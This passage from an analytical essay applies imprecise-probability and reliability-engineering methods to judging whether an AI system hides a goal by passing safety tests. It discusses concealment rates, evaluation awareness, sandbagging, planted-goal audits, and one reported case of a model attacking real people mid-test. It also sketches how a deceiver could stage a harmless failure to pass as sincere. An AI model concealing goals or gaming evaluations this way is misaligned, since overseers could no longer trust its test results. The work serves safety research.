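KL neighbourhoods are dangerous here because they exclude any strategy to which the best guess gives zero probability. Any distribution that allows such a strategy has infinite divergence from the best guess, so an observer who left out perfect concealment could not restore it by choosing a larger radius. Contamination does not have this problem, because the contaminating distribution can be anything.

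A neighbourhood around a best guess is justified if the guess rests on relevant evidence and could be wrong in either direction. Neither condition clearly holds for concealment. Most of the evidence comes from systems that were caught or from less capable ones, so the guess is probably too low. Half of a neighbourhood centred on it then covers even lower values, which are less likely still, so an observer would do better to move the centre upwards before choosing a radius.

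### Strategies that serve the system's own goal

A deceiver chooses strategies to serve its goals, so an observer could consider only strategies that would serve some plausible goal. Game theory narrows the options this way by assuming that each side responds as well as it can to the other's strategy. Standard game theory also assumes that both sides know the structure of the game, including how likely each kind of opponent is, but a safety team doesn't know this.

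David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), written with counterterrorism and auctions in mind. The defender first writes down the opponent's decision problem as the opponent would see it. Because the defender doesn't know the opponent's values and beliefs, the defender puts a probability distribution over them, draws from it many times, and works out the opponent's best action for each draw. The defender then uses the frequency of each action as the probability that the opponent will take it.

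For a hidden goal, suppose that the system gives probability *s* to being in a test. If it acts on its goal, it gains *g* if the situation is real. If the situation is a test, it loses *V*, the value it places on its future opportunities. It does better to conceal the goal when *sV* is greater than (1 − *s*)*g*, which means when

*s* > *g*/(*g* + *V*).

A system that values its future four times as much as the immediate gain will therefore conceal its goal if it thinks the chance of a test is above 20%. Suppose the observer considers *V* equally likely to be one, four or nine times *g*, and all values of *s* equally likely. The system then conceals its goal with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on *V*, and 0.73 on average. If acting on the goal always sets off the alarm, *q* is also 0.73, and the posterior after a clean result is 0.079.

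Adversarial risk analysis usually ends with a single distribution like this one. An observer who cannot weight the three cases can keep the whole range, from *V* = *g* to *V* = 9*g*. This gives a concealment rate between 0.5 and 0.9 and a posterior between 0.055 and 0.095. The posterior range is narrower than 0.023 to 0.105, and the observer can explain its endpoints, but it still includes the threshold of 0.091 for *L* = 10. The range also depends on the assumption about *s*. If the system is good enough at spotting tests that *s* is always above 0.5 in a test, it conceals its goal in all three cases and *q* is 1.

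*V* also depends on the observer. If the observer withholds every system regardless of the test result, a system gains nothing by passing. To estimate *V*, the observer needs to know what the system expects the observer to do, which depends on what the system thinks the observer expects of it, and so on. In practice, analysts stop after a few steps and use a broad distribution for the rest.

Restricting the set to strategies that serve a goal is justified if the system plans competently, but current models don't always do so. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on safety tests and on similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. A deceiver trying to pass would do better in the tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's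 model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model can therefore behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

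An observer whose priors cover only competent strategists would leave such systems out. This is a fairly safe mistake when deciding whether to deploy, because it removes low concealment rates and so raises the bottom of the range. A more serious mistake would be to misjudge the system's goal and remove a strategy with a concealment rate near the top. The digital organisms that replicated slowly only when researchers were checking had no goal from which anyone could have predicted that behavior.

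### Strategies that fit independent checks

Economists often study quantities that their data cannot settle, so they work with the *identified set*, which contains every value that even unlimited data could not rule out. In an example from Giacomini and colleagues, economists observe how wages and employment move together, but each movement mixes changes in supply with changes in demand. Suppose that supply rises with wages, demand falls with them, and wages and employment tend to rise together. The elasticity of supply must then lie between two ratios that economists can estimate from the data. If wage growth and employment growth each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, the elasticity is between 0.5 and 2. More data would make the estimates of these bounds more precise but would not narrow the range to a single value.

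A safety team can look for similar limits on concealment, using facts it can establish without relying on the system's good behaviour. It may know exactly what information the system received during a test, or it may build the test from records of real use. Suppose a test consists of 20 tasks taken from such records, and the team has established that the system cannot tell them from the originals. The system must then behave in the test as it does in real use. If testers notice every case of misbehaviour, a system that would misbehave in one real task in ten passes with probability 0.12, and one that would misbehave in one in a hundred passes with probability 0.82. A concealment rate near 1 is still possible, but only if the system hardly ever misbehaves in tasks like these, in which case it also does less damage in them.

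This is the best way to justify an upper limit on *q* below 1, because the limit comes from something the deceiver cannot choose. But records of past use don't contain future events, so a system that is waiting for a rare opportunity could pass every such test. The limit also depends on the system being unable to tell the difference, and a more capable model may be able to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's pre-release tests of new models that many of the properties that allow overseers to catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A team that relies on such a limit would have to check it again for every model.

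### Rates measured on planted goals

Researchers can measure concealment more directly by giving a system a hidden goal and seeing whether auditors find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score highly with *reward models*, the automatic graders that developers use in training, even where the graders were wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three found it, and the fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not.

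One miss in four suggests a concealment rate of 0.25, but four teams are far too few to establish it. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.006 to 0.81, and even that assumes the teams are interchangeable, although the team that failed had less to work with.

Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers built AI agents to audit the same model. A single agent found the goal in 13% of its attempts, and pooling the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%, which gives concealment rates of 0.87 and 0.58. At *L* = 10, an observer would withhold a system after a clean result from the single agent (posterior 0.092) but deploy it after a clean result from the pooled attempts (posterior 0.064). The model was the same in both cases, so the concealment rate depends on the audit as well as the system, and a rate estimated for one audit cannot be applied to another.

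In December 2025, AISI published an exercise in detecting planted sandbagging. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried ten detection methods but could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging. Further training on correct answers restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so treating improvement as a sign of sandbagging would produce false alarms. This result is useful because an audit that includes only systems with hidden goals can estimate only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

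*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, is the largest exercise of this kind and consists of 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and does not disclose it when asked. The success of automated auditors varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

### How often models recognise tests

Measurements of test recognition bear on *r*, but they count different things. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where Claude Mythos 5.2 treated an audit as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It found signs of this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview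 Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The share was higher in the situations that matter most for safety, such as when a model might resist being shut down. In one test before release, AISI found that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

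The choice between these figures can determine whether the observer deploys the system. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, an *r* of 0.43 gives a concealment rate of 0.54 and a posterior of 0.060 after a clean result. An *r* of 0.96 raises these to 0.97 and 0.102. At *L* = 10, the observer would deploy the system in the first case and withhold it in the second. Neither figure directly measures *r*, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may conclude that it isn't, and a model that recognises a test may not act any differently. Nobody knows whether systems with hidden goals, which have more reason to look for signs of a test, recognise tests as often as the models in these measurements do.

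Recognising an evaluation matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. As cheema points out, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect. Hsu and Arnesen found no significant change from simply telling models that they were being evaluated. Telling them the evaluation's purpose had a large effect, positive when the stated purpose was correct and negative when it was wrong. By contrast, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, describing it as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This result is tentative and concerns a single task. It may not conflict with Hsu and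 Arnesen's, because the added line also hinted at the benchmark's purpose.

All these figures go out of date quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months. An upper limit on *r* based on the previous year's models would have been much too low.

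### Whether planted goals resemble real ones

One reason to rely on planted goals is that they can produce behaviour beyond what the researchers trained. The model in Marks and colleagues' study also exploited grader errors that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had apparently acquired something like a general goal and not just a list of habits. Another reason is that some real hidden goals would also be planted. Pistillo and Stix point out that an insider or a hostile state could deliberately build misalignment into a model, and audits of planted goals are fairly direct evidence about that danger.

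A goal that emerged during ordinary training could differ from a planted one in ways that affect concealment. It might be more closely tied to the system's other abilities, since researchers usually add a planted goal late and with little training. The system might also hide the goal because it understands what would happen if the goal were discovered, whereas a planted model may hide its goal only because researchers trained it not to confess. *AuditBench* shows that such details matter, since changing only the planting method makes a behaviour much easier or harder to find. The auditors in these exercises also know there is probably something to find.

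Some of the errors may lead us to overestimate concealment. In AISI's exercise, one team was trying to defeat the other, while a goal that emerged by accident would have only the system itself working on its behalf. An experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, also from 2025, comes closer to this accidental case. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive and to sabotage safety work, though it had not been trained to do either.

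Researchers have few natural cases for comparison. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings, reports that models could sandbag when prompted, but that there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. In later tests, AISI did not see Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the tests. The absence of natural cases is a clean result too, and its value as evidence depends on the same unknown *q*.

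Planted goals are therefore better evidence that concealment can be high than that it must stay below some limit. If auditors miss a planted goal 87% of the time, an observer who relies on that kind of audit has no good reason to set the upper limit on *q* below 0.87. Successful audits don't guarantee a low *q* for a system more capable than the ones audited. An upper limit has to come from independent checks or from an argument about what the system could gain.

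### Whether the ends of a range are arbitrary

Jon Williamson objects that the ends of a range are exact numbers too. This objection is harder to dismiss when someone has to write those numbers down. A critic could add that specifying a set requires making up at least as much as specifying a single number, and that a set is harder to use.

Part of the answer is that some limits are not arbitrary, whereas no single number is a similarly natural choice. A concealment rate cannot exceed 1, so an observer who uses 1 as the upper limit is only declining to rule anything out. The 0.2 in the running example is arbitrary, but a cautious observer never uses it when deciding about deployment.

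Unlike a uniform distribution, a range also gives the same result however the unknown quantity is described. If a team knows only that *q* is between 0.2 and 0.99, the posterior lies between 0.023 and 0.104 whether the team describes concealment by *q* or by the average number of tests before an alarm. Giacomini and colleagues note that KL neighbourhoods have the same advantage, because their radius does not depend on how the quantities are described.

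I think a better reply is that the observer seldom needs an exact limit. Deployment after a clean result is worthwhile under every prior in the set if none of them has an average *q* above 8.55/*L*. At *L* = 5 this holds whatever the limit is. At *L* = 10 the observer only has to judge whether an average above 0.855 is credible, and at *L* = 20 whether one above 0.43 is. Someone who can't choose between limits of 0.6 and 0.61 may well be able to defend an answer to one of these questions.

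The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung try to make the set's boundary less sharp by giving each distribution a weight between 0 and 1 and reducing the weight of those that predict the evidence badly. A barely credible prior then counts for less than a central one. But the starting weights are also exact numbers, and in this case the evidence does little to correct them. If *q* = 0.2 and *q* = 1 both start with a weight of 1, a clean result lowers the first to 0.92 and leaves the second unchanged.

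Pistillo and Stix recommend that agencies state the results they expect before testing, then compare them with the actual results. A team could also fix its set of priors before testing. The set's limits would be just as arbitrary, but this would prevent the team from moving them once it knew which ones allowed deployment.

The objection still applies when the decision depends on a limit that the evidence does not determine. At *L* = 10, the two rates from Anthropic's automated auditors, 0.58 and 0.87, fall on either side of 0.855. An observer who then sets the limit at 0.8 must justify that choice as much as one who simply assumes 0.6, and the difference between a limit of 0.8 and no limit grows with every further clean result. Without an independent check to support 0.8, the only limit that needs no defence is 1, and with that limit the test cannot justify deployment.

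## Whether test evidence can narrow the set

If an observer cannot justify a limit on *q* below 1, further testing can supply one only for some starting sets of priors, because other sets stay just as wide however much evidence arrives.

### Belief inertia

Start with a vacuous set, whose members give a hidden goal every probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the evidence has probability *a* if the system has a hidden goal and *b* if it is sincere, and neither is zero. A member with prior *p* then has the posterior

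*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*].

As *p* rises from 0 to 1, this expression also rises continuously from 0 to 1, so it takes every value in between. A member ends at a posterior of *t* if its prior odds are *t*/(1 − *t*) multiplied by *b*/*a*, and a vacuous set contains such a member for every *t*. The range is therefore still 0 to 1 after the evidence. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

The proof holds even if every member assigns the test the same accuracy. Suppose *q* is 0.2 for all of them, and the system gives 20 clean results in a row. A sincere system is about 34 trillion times more likely to produce this run than a system with a hidden goal. But a member that started with odds of 34 trillion to one on a hidden goal ends at even odds, and members that started with much higher odds still give a hidden goal a probability close to 1.

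Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, notes that Isaac Levi described the problem in 1980 and that Walley knew of it. Walley called vacuous models "rather trivial" and thought this appropriate, since complete ignorance is a rather trivial state. Bradley agrees. A vacuous set includes probability functions on which the future is likely to be the opposite of the past, so evidence will support few conclusions that hold for every function in the set.

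James Joyce accepts belief inertia for a coin of completely unknown bias, because someone with no opinion about how data bear on a question cannot learn from the data. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that Joyce cannot confine the problem to such coins. Joyce wants a person's set to contain every distribution compatible with the evidence. Before any evidence arrives, nearly every distribution qualifies, so the probability range for almost any claim starts at 0 to 1 and stays there until the evidence logically settles the claim. Vallinder concludes that people who use sets must either accept that the choice of a starting set is largely subjective or add something to the theory, such as weights on the set's members.

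This kind of inertia does not arise in the running example because the observer fixed the prior at 0.10. Fixing the prior was a substantive judgement that an observer who insisted on including every prior compatible with the evidence could not have made.

### Nearly vacuous sets

Walley's own answer was to use sets that are vacuous about the next observation but not about everything. Suppose that developers could open up a system and see for certain whether it has a hidden goal. They inspect *n* systems trained in the same way and find hidden goals in *m* of them. Each prior in Walley's set then gives the next system a probability of

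(*k*γ + *m*) / (*k* + *n*)

of having a hidden goal. Here γ is the probability that the prior gave before any inspections, and *k* measures its stubbornness, as the number of inspections that the starting opinion is worth. The set fixes *k* and lets γ be anything between 0 and 1. The range is therefore 0 to 1 at the start, and after *n* inspections it runs from

*m*/(*n* + *k*) to (*m* + *k*)/(*n* + *k*).

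With *k* = 2 and hidden goals in 10 of 100 systems, the range is 0.098 to 0.118. This is the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, which also handles more than two categories. Evidence can narrow the range because the priors in the set share some assumptions. For example, the order of the inspections is irrelevant under every prior, and the probability that exactly one of the next two systems has a hidden goal is always at most 1/2.

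Without a limit on stubbornness, *k*, there will be some member who disregards whatever finite record is observed, and the range stays at 0 to 1. Vallinder proves that excluding extreme starting opinions cannot replace this limit. Even if every member must start with a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, a member with γ = 0.85 and *k* = 6,000 still gives the next toss a 0.8 probability of heads after 500 heads and 500 tails. In Bradley's view, the choice of *k* expresses how much risk of error a person is willing to take, and no principle of rationality settles it.

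### When the test is imperfect

An AI system's hidden goal is a *latent* variable, meaning one that developers can observe only through its imperfect effects on something else. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) identifies a condition under which people who start with a nearly vacuous set of priors can learn nothing about such a variable. An earlier version, *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2007), describes the condition as easily satisfied in the most common statistical problems.

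In the running example, suppose a team knows that *q* is exactly 0.6 and that sincere systems set off false alarms 5% of the time. It tests 100 different systems once each and gets 91 clean results and 9 alarms. Perfect inspections could refute the view that every system has a hidden goal by finding one sincere system, but imperfect tests can't, because systems with hidden goals also produce both clean results and alarms. As γ approaches 1, the prior concentrates on the view that every system has a hidden goal. The test results have a positive probability under that view, so the posterior concentrates there too. Likewise, as γ approaches 0, both concentrate on the view that no system has a hidden goal. The probability that the next system has a hidden goal therefore still ranges from 0 to 1.

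Piatti and colleagues take the result as strong evidence against using near-ignorance in real statistical problems, since they consider latent variables by far the most common case. Testing cannot replace a judgement about how often training produces hidden goals, so a safety team has to build some limit into the set before the first test.

### Dropping priors that predicted badly

The members that kept the range from narrowing in that example had predicted the record extremely badly. If every system has a hidden goal, 91 clean results and 9 alarms are about 40 billion times less probable than if one system in ten has one. It seems unreasonable to let such members determine the answer.

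Vallinder discusses a proposal to discard any member of the set that gave the evidence a probability below some threshold, and points out that the order of the evidence can then matter and that the set can end up empty. With a threshold of 0.1, both happen in the original running example, where the prior is 0.10 and *q* is between 0.2 and 1. Suppose the system gives a clean result and then an alarm. Every member remains after the clean result, but they all then give the alarm a probability below 0.08, so none remains after the second test. If the same results come in the opposite order, the members with *q* below 0.45 remain after both tests.

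Comparing each member with the best predictor, instead of with a fixed number, ensures that at least one member remains. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a strict version in 1993 that keeps only the members that made the evidence most probable. Vallinder's deeper objection applies to all these rules. People adopted sets of priors to avoid going beyond their evidence, and these rules go beyond it when they discard a member that the evidence has not refuted.

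Staged behaviour adds a further difficulty, because the most worrying prior also predicts clean results best. Suppose that after 20 clean results the observer drops every prior that gave those results less than 80% of the probability that the best prior gave them. The remaining probabilities of a hidden goal run from 0.046 to 0.237, and the highest still comes from the prior that assumes perfect concealment, so the rule has removed only the low end of the range. In the case of the 100 systems, the rule would remove the absurd priors, but only because the team knew *q*. If *q* is unknown, a prior on which every system has a hidden goal and conceals it 91% of the time fits that record perfectly.

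### What a cap on concealment does

With a prior of 0.10 and *n* clean results, independent once the kind of system and its *q* are fixed, the posterior probability of a hidden goal is

0.10*q*ⁿ / (0.10*q*ⁿ + 0.90 × 0.95ⁿ).

If *q* can be anything from 0.2 to 1, the range widens from 0.023–0.105 after one clean result to roughly 0–0.24 after 20.

| Clean results in a row | Upper probability if *q* is at most 1 | Upper probability if *q* is at most 0.95 | Upper probability if *q* is at most 0.9 |
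|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.100 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 0.157 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| 20 | 0.237 | 0.100 | 0.036 |
| 50 | 0.591 | 0.100 | 0.007 |

Each clean result multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by *q*/0.95, where *q* is the rate at which systems with hidden goals pass and 0.95 is the rate at which sincere systems pass. If *q* is capped below 0.95, every clean result lowers the probability of a hidden goal under every member of the set. Without such a cap, no number of clean results can bring the upper probability below 0.10.

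The exact cap determines how much testing the observer needs. At *L* = 20, deployment requires a probability below 0.048. Reaching that takes 15 clean results with a cap of 0.9 and 76 with a cap of 0.94.

The cap also has to apply to each system, not just to the average. An average of at most 0.8 keeps the upper probability after one clean result down to 0.086. But if three-quarters of systems with hidden goals are perfect concealers and the rest have a *q* of 0.2, the average is still 0.8, yet the probability of a hidden goal after 20 clean results is 0.189, because the tests have ruled out the poor concealers and left the perfect ones. Measuring an average concealment rate across many planted goals therefore does not establish the kind of limit that makes long test records informative.

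### What unlimited testing leaves open

A sincere system would eventually set off a false alarm, and the first alarm would rule out a perfect concealer. A longer record would therefore normally eliminate the prior that raised the upper probability to 0.237.

More test evidence would not rule out a system that conceals its goal at a rate of exactly 0.95, because its results match a sincere system's, including the false alarms. If the record grows without limit and 5% of the results are alarms, the lower probability of a hidden goal tends to 0, while the upper probability stays at 0.10. Within that range, the posterior depends on how much of the original 0.10 a prior in the set places on perfect imitators. If the prior places half of it on them, the posterior tends to 0.053, and if it places all of it on them, the posterior stays at 0.10. No test can revise this share, because an imitator is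 exactly as likely as a sincere system to produce any given record.

Statisticians call a quantity *partially identified* when even unlimited data would narrow it only to a range. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) shows that in an ordinary Bayesian analysis of such a quantity, the data eventually determine the range, but the prior determines how probability is spread within it.

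Testing many systems does not remove the problem. Suppose developers test a huge number of systems trained in the same way, and 91.5% of the results are clean. Let *h* be the share of systems with a hidden goal and *q* their average concealment rate. Then 0.915 = *hq* + 0.95(1 − *h*), which gives

*h* = 0.035/(0.95 − *q*).

The share of systems with a hidden goal is 4.7% if *q* is 0.2, 10% if *q* is 0.6, and 100% if *q* is 0.915. The test results fit all three values of *q* equally well.

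Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, deal with this by splitting the prior into two parts. Data can revise the first part, which in this case concerns the overall rate of clean results. Data can never revise the second part, which concerns *h* once that rate is given. They keep one prior for the first part and admit every prior for the second, as in the macroeconomic method described earlier. In the example, this takes three steps:

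1. Start with an ordinary prior for the rate of clean results and update it by Bayes' rule.
2. For each possible rate, find the smallest and largest *h* that fit it, given whatever limits on *q* the observer can defend.
3. Average the smallest values over the posterior for the rate, and do the same for the largest values. The two averages are the lower and upper expected values of *h*.

If the posterior for the rate of clean results averages 0.915 and *q* lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the expected share of systems with hidden goals lies between 0.047 and 0.233. A Bayesian who spreads probability evenly over that range of *q*, independently of the rate of clean results, would expect a share of 0.094. The apparent precision of that figure comes from the assumption about *q*, because the data do not support 0.094 over other values in the range.

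More tests make the estimate of the rate of clean results more precise, but only better limits on *q* can narrow the remaining uncertainty about *h*. If independent checks established that *q* lies between 0.2 and 0.3, the range for *h* would shrink to between 0.047 and 0.054. In *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions*, Read and Zhu (2026) similarly argue that in economic models with tight restrictions, the part of the prior that data cannot revise hardly matters.

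*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) places a prior only on what the data can identify, then works out which values of the other quantities fit. Sometimes no values fit, which shows that an assumption is wrong. For instance, if 97% of the systems gave clean results, no share of hidden goals would fit a *q* of at most 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 5%. Either the team would have overestimated the false alarm rate, or some systems would be passing more often than sincere ones should.

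### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who certify safety-critical software have a similar problem. They want to show that a system rarely fails, and often their only evidence is a record without failures. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, is a form of robust Bayesian analysis for this purpose. Researchers first applied it to systems such as nuclear protection software, which shuts a reactor down when something goes wrong. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to autonomous vehicles.

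The assessor states only their confidence *w* that the failure probability is at most *a*, the engineers' target, and not a full prior. They then ask how confident they can be, after *n* trials without failure, that the probability is at most *b*, a less demanding limit that the system has to meet. The set contains every prior that agrees with the assessor's statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in *b*.

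That member has only two points. It puts probability *w* on a failure probability of exactly *a*, because among systems that meet the target, these are the least likely to run without failure. It puts the remaining 1 − *w* just above *b*, because among systems that break the limit, these are the most likely to do so. The guaranteed confidence is

*w*(1 − *a*)ⁿ / [*w*(1 − *a*)ⁿ + (1 − *w*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

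For the vehicles, *b* is the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven by humans in 2013, and *a* is a hundredth of that. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the vehicle meets the target needs about 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. One who starts 10% confident needs 476 million, and a standard statistical test that uses no prior needs 275 million.

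Under this method, miles driven without a death count as evidence of safety because every vehicle that breaks the limit has at least a probability *b* of causing a death in each mile, so it cannot pass indefinitely. But no number of miles can support a limit stricter than the target *a*, because the assessor did not specify where below *a* the failure probability might be.

Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst-case prior for one question may not be the worst case for another. An assessor who uses the worst prior for the expected failure rate to calculate confidence in a limit will get an answer that is too optimistic. Coarse records can have a similar effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that count a classifier's errors without separating missed dangers from false alarms,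 and found that even deliberately cautious use of such logs can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### When success can lower confidence

The formula assumes that trials are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for some doubt about this. In its model, a failure on one test can raise or lower the probability of a failure on the next. At one extreme, the system either passes every test or fails every test.

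One example uses a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, a target in the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. If the tests all pass or all fail together, a system that only just breaks this limit passes any number of them with a probability of about 0.9999. A reliable system whose tests are independent will eventually fail one, unless it is perfect. A very long record without failures is therefore more probable for the system that breaks the limit.

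Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. The guaranteed confidence that the system meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 rises from 0.75 to about 0.90 after 35,000 tests without failure, then falls to 0.85 after 100,000 and 0.09 after 500,000. Salako and Zhao prove that, for a continuous prior over failure probabilities, this confidence always tends to zero as failure-free tests accumulate if the assessor gives positive correlation any nonzero probability. Doubts about negative correlation have almost no effect on it.

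Salako and Zhao defend this result by giving two realistic reasons why a bad system might show no failures. The tests may have been too easy to be representative, or the procedure for judging the results may have missed the failures. At some point, these explanations become more plausible than extraordinary luck.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a follow-up by the same researchers, considers software simple enough that it might contain no faults. Passing more tests then cannot eventually destroy the assessor's confidence, because fault-free software would also pass every test, but the confidence levels off. If the assessor is 70% sure that the software is fault-free and gives positive correlation between tests a probability of 5%, their confidence never rises above about 93%.

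The follow-up also finds that a record with a few failures can support more confidence than one with none. An isolated failure among successes shows that the tests do not all pass or fail together, and enough further successes can then bring confidence close to 1.

The running example behaves the same way. After 20 clean results, the upper probability of a hidden goal is 0.237. After 19 clean results and one alarm, it is only 0.10, because the alarm rules out a perfect concealer. If sincere systems never set off false alarms, the upper probability would also stay constant, at 0.10, through any run of clean results.

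### Where the likeness to staged behaviour ends

Testing a system that behaves well because it recognises tests is an extreme case of correlated testing, since the same ability lets it pass every test. Reliability engineers address correlated testing by drawing test cases at random from a realistic profile of use and checking the procedure that judges the results. This gives them good reason to expect the tests to reveal failures in ordinary software, which does not look for signs that it is being tested. The remedy may not work against a deceptive AI system, because tests with perfectly representative content can still differ from real use in some detail that the system notices.

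The lesson about isolated failures does not transfer safely to AI systems either, because a system that understood the observer's reasoning could fail on purpose to make its record look natural, which faulty software does not do. It could set off a harmless alarm in one test out of 20 and so become the perfect imitator that no amount of testing can detect.

Salako and Zhao's model also assumes that the overall failure probability is the same on every trial, but staged behaviour means behaving differently in testing and in use. Another model in Zhao and colleagues' study is closer to this case. In it, a company has driven a vehicle in city A without a death and wants to use it in city B. The assessor has some, but not complete, confidence that the vehicle is no more dangerous in B than in A.

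If the assessor is certain, every mile in A counts as a mile in B, and the 69 million miles are enough for both cities. With 99% confidence, the company needs another 19 million miles in B. With 80% confidence, it needs another 170 million, more than if it had started from scratch in B with the same 90% confidence in the target that the assessor had for A. At 80% confidence, miles in A alone can never raise the guaranteed confidence about B above 0.78. Extra miles in A eventually lower it, because a longer flawless record there is stronger evidence that A is the easier city.

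If city A stands for testing and city B for deployment, the assessor's 80% is the probability that the system behaves at least as well in deployment as it did in testing. An engineer can support a high figure by comparing the two cities' roads and weather. A safety team would have to show that the AI system cannot distinguish testing from deployment, or has no reason to behave differently in them. If the team cannot show this, it would have to deploy the system to get the remaining evidence, just as the engineer would need miles driven in city B.

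## When learning a test result widens the range

With belief inertia, a wide range stays as wide as it was. A set of priors can also turn an exact probability into a range, whatever the test result. In the running example, every prior gives a hidden goal a probability of exactly 0.10, and *q* lies between 0.2 and 1. After a clean result the probability lies between 0.023 and 0.105, and after an alarm it lies between 0 and 0.64. Both ranges extend below and above 0.10, so the observer knows before running the test that either result will make their opinion less precise.

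This is *dilation*. A test dilates the probability of a claim *A* if, for every possible result *B*,

P̲(*A* | *B*) < P̲(*A*) ≤ P̄(*A*) < P̄(*A* | *B*).

This widening cannot happen to someone with a single prior, because if one result raises their probability, the other must lower it. According to Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation*, Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld noticed the effect while responding to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of free information. Good published the first account of the effect in 1974.

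### When a test dilates

Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman proved the main theorems about dilation in 1993. One theorem is that if a test dilates a claim and the set of priors is closed and convex, the result and the claim are independent under at least one prior in the set. In the running example, that prior has an average *q* of 0.95, which makes the test uninformative. A clean result is evidence against a hidden goal under priors with a lower average *q*, and evidence for one under priors with a higher average *q*. An alarm has the opposite effect in each case.

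A committee of two, one certain that *q* is 0.2 and the other certain that it is 1, produces the same dilation, although neither member thinks the test is worthless. Convexity matters here because the uninformative prior appears only as a mixture of their opinions, with a weight of one-sixteenth on *q* = 0.2.

An uninformative prior is necessary for dilation but not sufficient. If *q* lies between 0.95 and 1, the range after a clean result is 0.100 to 0.105, which does not extend below the original 0.10. Seidenfeld and Wasserman also showed that dilation occurs if each result lowers the claim's probability under some prior that starts at the lowest value and raises it under some prior that starts at the highest. All the priors in the running example start at 0.10, so this condition holds whenever the set includes values of *q* on both sides of 0.95. Pedersen and Wheeler found a condition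 that is both necessary and sufficient for closed, convex sets. Each result must lower the claim's probability under every prior whose updated probability is close enough to the lowest, and raise it under every prior whose updated probability is close enough to the highest.

Capping concealment below 0.95 therefore prevents dilation, just as it made long clean records informative. If *q* lies between 0.2 and 0.9, the range is 0.023 to 0.095 after a clean result and 0.18 to 0.64 after an alarm. These ranges are still wide, but each lies entirely on one side of the prior of 0.10, so the observer at least learns whether the result raises or lowers the probability.

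### The three prisoners

The classic case of dilation involves a reporter whose strategy is unknown. Prisoners A, B and C are awaiting execution, and the authorities have picked one at random for parole. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. The guard, who cannot lie or refuse to answer, names B.

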